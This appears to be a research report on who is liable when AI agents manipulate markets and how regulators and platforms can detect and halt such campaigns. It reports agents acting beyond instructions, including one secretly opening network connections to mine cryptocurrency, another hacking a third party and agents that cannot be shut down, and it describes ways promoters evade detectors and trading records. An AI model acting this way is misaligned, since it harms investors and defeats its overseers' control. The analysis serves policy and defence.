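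How a program was trained affects what its builder could have foreseen. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, notes that builders usually test trading programs on past prices. The program's own orders can't change those prices, so it can't learn that moving them is profitable. In a simulated market where its orders did affect prices, Mizuta's program found a manipulative strategy that its builder hadn't intended. A builder who used only past prices therefore has a stronger argument that they couldn't have foreseen the manipulation.

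That excuse is much weaker for a language model, which was probably trained on many descriptions of pump-and-dump schemes and doesn't need to discover them by trial and error. Agents have found other unwelcome ways to get resources. Marino and Juels cite a case at Alibaba, where researchers discovered that an agent they were developing had opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without being told to.

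A professional who builds a trading agent in late 2026 would struggle to argue that manipulation was unforeseeable. A retail investor who connects a ready-made agent to a brokerage account could argue this more convincingly, because they probably lack the skill to test the agent and haven't read the research. But even that investor can become liable later if they discover the false post and let the agent keep selling, because they then know about the deception and are profiting from it.

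### An agent nobody appears to own

If an agent's owner is hiding, the law applies to them as it would to anyone else, but finding them is difficult. The problem is harder if the agent holds the keys to its own crypto wallet and nobody can switch it off. Marino and Juels describe a service that lets developers run crypto agents on a decentralised network, and warn that there may be no way to identify or disable such an agent. Truth Terminal was not an example, since Ayrey ran it.

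Someone launched the agent, and a court could judge that person by what they knew at the time. Releasing a profit-seeking agent while giving up the power to stop it could be evidence of recklessness. The case would be weaker against someone who launched an agent for a harmless purpose, such as answering customers' questions, and could not have foreseen that it would start trading.

If nobody can find the person who launched an agent, authorities may still be able to reach its money. Marino and Juels explain that exchanges and custodial wallets, where a company holds the keys for its customers, are points of control. Issuers of some stablecoins, tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze those tokens. An agent could avoid these controls by using exchanges in countries with weak rules or services that hide where money came from.

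US authorities can also bring a forfeiture case against property without identifying its owner. But they must usually connect the property to an offence, and there may have been no offence if no human had the required intent. Authorities might then have access to the money but no clear legal ground for keeping it.

### Developers, brokers and wallet providers

A developer who advertises an agent for pumping shares may be committing fraud or aiding it. The developer of a general-purpose model is much harder to hold liable. Aiding and abetting requires that another person broke the law, so it doesn't apply when an innocent owner's agent manipulates the market unprompted. If the owner did break the law, the SEC must still show that the developer helped knowingly or recklessly. The Supreme Court ruled in 1994 that private investors can't sue for aiding and abetting securities fraud.

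Developers and brokers know more than their customers about the risk across all agents. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of running a pump-and-dump in a given year, an individual owner could reasonably call the risk remote. Across the 150,000 agentic accounts that Robinhood reported, that rate would mean about 15 schemes a year, so the company could be almost certain that some of its customers' agents would manipulate a market. But courts rarely treat this kind of general knowledge as aiding. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that social-media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their ordinary services. That case involved a different law, but a model developer would cite it.

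Negligence is a more flexible basis for claims against developers. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends it, with qualifications, as a way to govern how AI models are developed and released, but he focuses mainly on physical injury. In 2025, a Florida court let several claims about product design proceed in a case over the death of a teenager who had used a Character.AI chatbot. US courts often reject negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial, so an investor who lost $200 on battery shares would have a much weaker claim against the company that trained the model.

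Regulated brokers have clearer duties. The SEC's Market Access Rule requires brokers that connect customers to exchanges to maintain risk controls, whether a person or a program places the orders. The rule covers orders, not posts, so a broker could comply with it and never see the false claim about the contract. The general duty to supervise is also a poor fit, because the provision concerns "another person" subject to the firm's supervision. A customer's agent is not a person, and Robinhood says it doesn't supervise outside agents.

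LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) reports that it is unsettled whether firms that license or enable autonomous trading systems for retail customers count as brokers. The question is hardest when a firm provides both the software and the route it uses to place orders.

A wallet provider's liability depends largely on whether it holds the keys. A company that only publishes wallet software can't stop a transfer and usually doesn't know about it. A custodial provider can freeze the funds, so if it receives convincing evidence of fraud and keeps serving the account, it may be helping the fraud knowingly or recklessly. That help can count as aiding and abetting only if a person committed the fraud.

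### Whether intent rules leave a gap

As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly brought a case over an agent manipulating a market without instruction. Recent SEC cases concern schemes that used claims about AI to attract investors. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) reports that hundreds of small investors lost more than $15 million in fake AI trading schemes. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a case in which two shell companies allegedly posed as real financial advisers and promoted AI trading signals that never existed. The alleged lies came from people, so these cases did not test the intent rules.

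OpenAI's agents hacked a third party without human instruction in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The securities lawyer Joseph Hall then asked what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime (*Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*).

Many legal scholars think the intent requirement leaves a gap in the law. Fletcher (2021), in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation*, argues that algorithms can't legally form scienter and that the intent of the human behind one is nearly impossible to establish except in egregious cases. She adds that this gives wrongdoers a reason to use algorithms as cover. Yavar Bathaee has also criticised applying intent tests to opaque systems, and Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl have examined how self-learning trading systems complicate manipulation law. Yadav raises the broader concern that a program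 given a legitimate goal may disrupt the market because that is an efficient way to reach it, and that Rule 10b-5 offers little protection if nobody intended the disruption.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose 2026 paper Lee and colleagues summarise, take the opposing view that courts can already assign responsibility for conduct by something without a mind. They point out that courts infer intent from behaviour and attribute it to companies. They suggest treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes after considering five factors: the system's autonomy, its persistence towards a goal, whether its designers meant it to win people's trust, how opaque it is and where it operates. The conduct would then be attributed to a human or a company, so the AI would not need to become a legal person.

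The disagreement is about whether intent can be attributed as easily as conduct. A company's guilty knowledge normally comes from a human employee. A standard restatement of US agency law, published in 2006, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. That makes it easy to treat the agent's post as the owner's, but an instrument has no intent to attribute. The five factors also describe the system more than its owner. A persistent, opaque agent could score highly on them even if its owner had tested it carefully, and a court that convicted the owner of fraud on that basis would in effect be abandoning the scienter requirement.

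A California law signed in October 2025 bars people who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Lee and colleagues stress that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law also doesn't establish the scienter that a federal fraud case requires.

The gap seems real but narrower than critics suggest. Recklessness and negligence cover owners who had a warning or should have looked for one, which probably includes most professionals. Some of Yadav's argument depends on programs that trade in microseconds, too fast for people to intervene. An online promotion takes hours or days, so an owner can read the posts before they appear. The gap is widest in criminal law, where prosecutors can't rely on negligence. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts they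 may turn to civil laws instead.

### The European focus on effects

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation reduces the problem by defining manipulation more by its effect on the market. Besides false information, Article 12 prohibits trades, orders and other behaviour that give misleading signals or push a price to an artificial level. This part of the article does not mention intent or negligence. Traders can avoid liability by showing that they had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. If an agent's trades distorted the battery company's share price, a regulator could fine the owner without proving what the owner intended.

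The rule for the false post is slightly more lenient because it uses an "ought to have known" standard. An owner who could not have foreseen the post might avoid liability for it in the EU too, unless the regulator succeeded in treating the whole campaign as misleading behaviour. The regulation also applies only to people and legal entities, so the regulator still has to find an owner and attribute the agent's conduct to them.

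EU investment firms that use trading algorithms must have controls to prevent the systems from being used for market abuse. A private investor using an agent has no equivalent duty. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU Enforcement Regime* finds the European system inadequate because misconduct is hard to detect in cross-border markets and criminal law usually requires proof of a guilty state of mind. The paper discusses replacing that requirement with a test based on harm to the market.

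### Proposals to change the rules

Fletcher likewise recommends dropping scienter and focusing on the harm an algorithm causes. This would close the gap completely, but it would work poorly for stories, because it would be hard to distinguish a manipulator from sincere investors who start a bubble by harm alone. Measuring the harm would also require estimating the share's fundamental value.

The Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act of 2023, a US Senate bill, would have made anyone who deploys an AI model liable for its violations of securities law unless they took reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg describes this as replacing scienter with negligence in practice. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Choudhuri objects that blanket liability would punish people for conduct they could not have foreseen and discourage useful AI, although the exception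 for reasonable steps addresses much of that objection. A better objection is that liability can't deter or compensate beyond what a defendant can pay. If an agent's posts cost 5,000 people $200 each, an owner with a $20,000 account can't cover the $1 million in losses.

Yadav doubts that a negligence standard would work well either. Firms have little reason to prevent errors if regulators tolerate them as a normal part of automated trading. But punishing small errors creates more potential defendants than regulators can pursue, and firms may take bigger risks to recover the cost of compliance. These objections are weaker for agents that post, since a rule requiring a person to approve each post about a share the agent holds would be cheap to follow and easy to understand.

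Choudhuri prefers a sliding scale, on which liability becomes stricter as an AI system gains autonomy and humans supervise it less. Companies that used an unsupervised system to prepare documents for a share offering would face strict liability, while those that used AI under close supervision to help draft routine reports would be liable only if they acted with scienter. An owner could exploit this scale by supervising in name only, for example by clicking "approve" on a hundred posts a minute to qualify for the more lenient standard.

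Other proposals impose duties before anything goes wrong. Cline wants courts to look for fault in how people designed, trained and released a system, which she calls "upstream scienter". Firms that recorded their design choices and tested for manipulation in simulated markets would be presumed to lack scienter, though a regulator could rebut that presumption. However, asking whether a design "foreseeably" produces manipulation sounds more like a test for negligence than for intent. The presumption could also reward firms for records and tests that don't prevent manipulation, since an agent that behaves well in a test may behave differently in a real market.

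*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) showed that a trading program can learn to spoof even when its builder never intended it, and introduced a method for preventing this. Training an agent never to spread a misleading story is much harder. Spoofing produces recognisable patterns of orders and cancellations, whereas a misleading story can take countless forms, and whether it is misleading depends on facts outside the market.

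Registering agents would address the problem of missing owners, but it would deter manipulators only if brokers, exchanges and platforms refused to serve agents without a responsible person attached. Manipulators have the least reason to register, and verifying an agent doesn't necessarily identify the human behind it. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft Ethereum standard that would verify agents' identities, limit their spending and let someone revoke their permissions. In the US, the proposed AI AGENT Act would direct a federal standards body to identify ways for agents to prove their identity to online platforms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*.

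Hall argues that Congress should act promptly instead of leaving regulators to develop the rules through trial-and-error enforcement, as they did with crypto (Davis Polk, *Agentic AI and securities law*, 2026). Early legislation would give owners clearer notice of their duties, but Congress would have to define those duties before any real case has shown how an agent manipulates a market without being told to.

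## How authorities and platforms can detect and stop a campaign

Liability protects buyers only if someone can trace a campaign before the promoter has sold. Suppose a promoter abroad uses AI accounts to push the small battery company, whose shares trade on Nasdaq at $4. The promoter buys shares for 30 days through several brokerage accounts, posts for two weeks under 300 invented names, then sells over three days.

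| Stage | What a US authority can see | What it can do | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Orders, under anonymous customer numbers | Ask brokers for names | Accounts in other people's names, or a foreign broker's pooled account |
| Posting | Public posts | Subpoena the platform for account records | False details, or real fans repeating the story |
| Price rise | Prices and trading volume | Pause or suspend trading | A steady rise, or a plausible reason for it |
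| Selling | Sell orders | Ask a court to freeze accounts | Money that has already gone abroad or into a crypto wallet |
| Afterwards | Most of the trading record | Sue, and ask foreign regulators for help | Delay, or a country that won't cooperate |

### While the promoter is buying

The promoter has to buy before posting, so the first traces of the campaign are in trading records. US brokers and exchanges report orders in listed shares to a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It gives each customer one anonymous number across all brokers, so an investigator can see when one customer has bought through five of them.

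CAT also used to hold customers' names, addresses and birth years. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) ended this for all customers, including foreign ones, mainly because a stolen database of investors would be dangerous. Investigators who want a name must now ask the broker that reported the order. Atkins told the exchanges in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT* (2026) that the SEC's staff would draft a rule to have the data reported directly to the SEC. That transition is unlikely to finish before late 2027.

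A careful promoter could also have hidden from the old database. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes how promoters in suspected pump-and-dump schemes now gather shares. They control accounts in other people's names, and those accounts sell their shares to a foreign omnibus account, in which a foreign institution pools many clients' trades. CAT's number then leads to the institution rather than the promoter, and the name on the account would also be the institution's.

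Brokers are better placed to notice the pattern, but FINRA found that some did not look for it across several days or across different customers. Twenty small purchases by one person can then look like purchases by twenty people. Brokers generally have 30 days after detecting suspicious activity to report it to the US Treasury. A broker that became suspicious on day 25 might not report it until day 55, eight days after the promoter's last sale, unless it treated the case as urgent and telephoned.

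Anyone can watch purchases of a meme coin on the blockchain as they happen, but authorities may have no broker to ask for the buyer's name.

### Recognising the accounts

Once the posts appear, the SEC can subpoena the platform for the names, phone numbers and internet addresses behind them, but it needs to know which accounts to ask about. It usually can't subpoena the platform for private messages, because US law requires a criminal warrant for those, and the SEC, as a civil agency, can't get one.

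Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss the battery company, and 300 of them belong to the promoter. GPTZero's reported error rates go up to 5 per cent for AI texts and 1 per cent for human ones. At those upper limits, checking one post from each account would catch 285 of the promoter's accounts and wrongly flag 97 honest ones.

Checking five posts from each account and requiring at least three flags would nearly eliminate both false positives and missed accounts if the detector's errors were independent. But an honest investor who polishes every post with a chatbot will be flagged every time. If 3 per cent of honest users do this, the method flags about 290 of them along with the promoter's 300 accounts, so almost half of the flagged accounts are innocent. The promoter can also evade detection entirely by instructing the model to write in a style that the detector misses.

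Investigators can instead look for accounts that act together. Suppose each of the 10,000 accounts posts about the company in ten of the last 1,000 hours, chosen at random. Of the 50 million possible pairs, fewer than one should have five or more posting hours in common by chance. A group of 300 accounts that repeatedly post in the same hours would stand out. But honest investors also post at the same times when they respond to the same earnings report or price jump. A promoter can also easily avoid detection by spreading the AI accounts' posts over the day.

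GPTZero's error rates and Cyabra's accuracy figure don't measure how well a method picks out one operator's accounts among real investors discussing a share. A regulator would probably do better to start with the people who bought before the posts and sold during the rise, then look for links between them and the accounts. This works whether a person or a model wrote the posts, but it fails if the seller traded under a false name or if the posts came from enthusiasts with no connection to the seller.

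### Platform rules and AI labels

Platforms can act sooner than a regulator because they don't have to prove fraud. X, for example, forbids networks of fake accounts but allows automated accounts that identify themselves. Its rules would prohibit the promoter's 300 personas but not an openly artificial account like Truth Terminal.

Enforcement depends on the same uncertain detection, and some platform features have made impersonation easier. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue badge that users took as a sign of a verified identity. The account that posted the fake image of a Pentagon explosion had one of these badges. The Commission also objected that X obstructed researchers seeking its public data, which outsiders need to find coordinated accounts.

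The transparency rules in the EU's AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026, add duties to disclose the use of AI. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the generators' output in a way that software can detect, although lawmakers agreed in May to give generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it.

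These rules will probably help more with careless publishers than with manipulators. Rewording a text can remove a hidden mark, and someone running an open model on their own computer can avoid adding one. A share tip may not count as a matter of public interest, and a promoter who skims each post could try to claim the exception. Even a clear label may not stop people from buying, since the price of GOAT rose even though its promoter was openly a bot.

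### When the price rises

US exchanges automatically limit sudden price moves through a system called Limit Up-Limit Down. For a $4 share in a small company, the limits are normally 10 per cent above and below the average price over the last five minutes. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

The limits move with the price, so a steady rise can avoid them. A share that gains 3 per cent every minute doubles in 24 minutes without a pause, because it stays about 8 per cent above its five-minute average. Sudden falls can also happen without a pause. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the pause that applies to large companies' shares never started in 300 runs with a false headline. An automatic freeze on the agents' own orders and strict loss limits, both outside the language model's control, each prevented the crashes.

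The SEC can go further and suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days. Since September 2025 it has done this to 14 companies based in Asia. According to Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026), the orders were nearly identical and cited recommendations by "unknown persons via social media". MDF Law's *SEC Suspends Trading in TechCreate Group Ltd. over Social Media Posts* explains that the posts about TechCreate, a Singapore company, asked investors to share screenshots of their trades.

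Trading suspensions are well suited to stopping AI campaigns because the SEC doesn't have to identify the promoter, prove intent to deceive or establish whether AI wrote the posts. But suspensions have tended to come late. Shares in QMMM, a digital marketing company, had risen nearly 1,000 per cent in less than three weeks before the SEC suspended trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). Anyone who sold near the top kept the proceeds unless a court froze them.

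A suspension stops new victims from buying, but it also harms those who have already bought, because they can't sell. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange kept their own halts in place after the SEC's ten-day suspensions ended, so some holders waited for months. Anonymous promotion can be enough to prompt a suspension, so someone who wanted to hurt a company could trigger one by running a crude AI campaign praising its shares.

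Genuine enthusiasm makes it harder to decide whether to suspend trading. The SEC did not suspend GameStop in January 2021, when Gill was openly recommending shares he held and hundreds of thousands of people were trading them. If 300 fake accounts had joined in, a suspension would have punished a large crowd for the actions of one operator. With meme coins, an exchange can stop trading a token on its own platform, but nobody can suspend trading in a liquidity pool that runs on a blockchain.

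### Following the money

US share sales settle after one business day, so the promoter could withdraw most of the money within a few days of selling. To stop this, the SEC needs a federal court to freeze the accounts. It has won freezes against "unknown traders" before learning their names, which helps when the money is still at a US broker. Once the promoter has converted the money into crypto and moved it to a private wallet, a US court may be able to enforce a freeze only through an exchange or stablecoin issuer that later handles it.

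More than 120 authorities have signed an agreement, run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), under which they can obtain bank, brokerage and ownership records for one another. But each request reveals only where the money went next, so if a promoter passes it through three countries, investigators may have to make three requests in turn. In September 2025 the SEC set up a Cross-Border Task Force for pump-and-dumps and other frauds involving foreign companies. Gibson Dunn describes trading suspensions as the task force's most visible tool so far, which is consistent with the difficulty of reaching the people responsible.

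Even domestic cases can take years. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for July 2026* (2026) describes a penny-stock scheme involving Enzolytics, in which the SEC alleges that 12 defendants made about $92 million. One defendant received money from the share sales in 2021 and 2022. The SEC sued in September 2024, and the first two defendants settled in July 2026 for a total of about $1.95 million. One of the two, the former chief executive, settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

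The SEC also has limited capacity. It brought 456 enforcement actions in the 2025 fiscal year, reportedly the fewest in about 20 years, and closed 1,095 matters without action. Its leaders say they prefer fewer, more serious cases. In July 2026 the SEC (2026) announced a Retail Fraud Working Group, whose targets include pump-and-dumps and market manipulation. The group is supposed to generate its own cases. This matters for AI campaigns because people who bought on the advice of a crowd of fake accounts may never realise they have anything to report.

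### What brokers can control

Some promoters no longer need to persuade anyone to buy. FINRA reports that criminals break into investors' accounts, sell their holdings and use the money to buy the share they are pumping. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) adds that criminals increasingly steal the logins of brokers' representatives, which give access to every account a representative handles. These thefts make it harder to tell whether AI stories move prices. If a share's price jumps while AI accounts are praising it, the posts may be a cover for purchases by hijacked accounts.

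FINRA has also described chat-group "investment clubs" that tell victims when to buy and at what price. The victims' orders arrive together and probably push the price up while accounts abroad sell. Even if a broker hasn't found the posts, it can see a burst of similar orders from customers who have never bought such a share before. It can then delay the orders or phone a few of the customers.

Trading agents need different controls. For brokerage firms that use agents, FINRA's oversight report for 2027 suggests detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no agent access to trading systems. The last suggestion can't apply to agents that retail customers connect to their accounts, since customers connect them to trade. Brokers could instead limit the size of these agents' orders and positions, and log what each agent read before it traded. Investigators could use those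 logs to identify a false story that had led many agents to trade at once.

Developers have built in few of these protections. Wang and Saxena examined 15 published designs for trading agents and found none that both tracked where a report came from and checked it against other sources before acting. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the language model. Commercial services may be safer than these academic designs, but developers often copy the designs.

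### What regulators have said about trading agents

In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about brokers that let AI agents trade for retail customers. Foster and Sherman (2026), the letter's lead signatories, asked whether agents could herd, manipulate markets or act on "social media rumors", and whether the SEC's existing powers were enough. They asked for answers by 31 July. On 13 August, elmerdata.ai (2026) reported in *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* that it had found no public response, and none appears to have followed by early December.

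The letter also urged the SEC to return to the issues behind a rule it had proposed in 2023 and withdrawn in 2025. That rule dealt with conflicts of interest in technology that brokers and advisers use to influence investors. It would have been relevant to a broker whose own agent favoured products that were profitable for the broker, but would have done little to stop outsiders from feeding false stories to customers' agents.

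SEC Chairman Atkins has shown more concern about regulating too early. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026), he warned that an agency "too inclined to treat novelty as inherently suspect" can suffocate innovation. FINRA says its existing rules apply to AI as to any other technology. By July, it had not begun formal rulemaking specific to AI but had indicated that rules would eventually come, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026).

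The Financial Stability Board, which advises the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that widespread use of similar models could make markets move together, and that generative AI could help people spread financial disinformation. In March 2025, an IOSCO consultation report listed malicious use among the main risks of AI. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee wrote in April 2025 that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. According to Wang and Saxena, the Bank warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

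These warnings mostly concern crashes and fraud. Trading pauses and order limits can address a crash caused by AI agents, because it is a price shock. None of the bodies that issued the warnings has proposed a way to stop a bubble that AI accounts start and sincere buyers then sustain, and it is hard to see which of their powers would let them do so.

### The cost of stronger measures

Stricter rules on posts would harm many honest people. In the example above, a platform that deleted every flagged account would silence about 290 real investors to remove 300 fake ones. Many of the 290 might use a chatbot because English is not their first language. Requiring everyone who discusses shares to prove their identity would make fake crowds more expensive to create, but would also deter employees who want to expose a company's fraud anonymously.

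A ban on AI-written analysis would also deprive small investors of some useful research, while professional investors would keep their own AI tools. AI helped Seeking Alpha's writers cover small companies that analysts had neglected, and Foster and Sherman accept that it may help people make "faster and better-informed decisions".

Limits on trades restrict speech much less. Suppose a false story leads 63 agents to spend $1 million on a share that normally trades $1 million a day, and brokers limit all agents' combined purchases of such a share to a tenth of its normal daily volume. The purchases would take ten days instead of one. By the square-root rule, they would eventually raise the price about as far, because they would be a smaller fraction of the volume traded over ten days, but volatility over that period would be higher. The battery company, however, would have about five days to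 deny the contract before the agents had spent half of the money. Agents that had done honest research would have to wait too, though only for thinly traded shares. Brokers would also need to share data to enforce a combined limit.

The delay helps only if someone can disprove the story in that time. If the agents were buying because of a hopeful essay about the company's prospects in 2035, the ten days would pass without a correction and they would spend the full $1 million.
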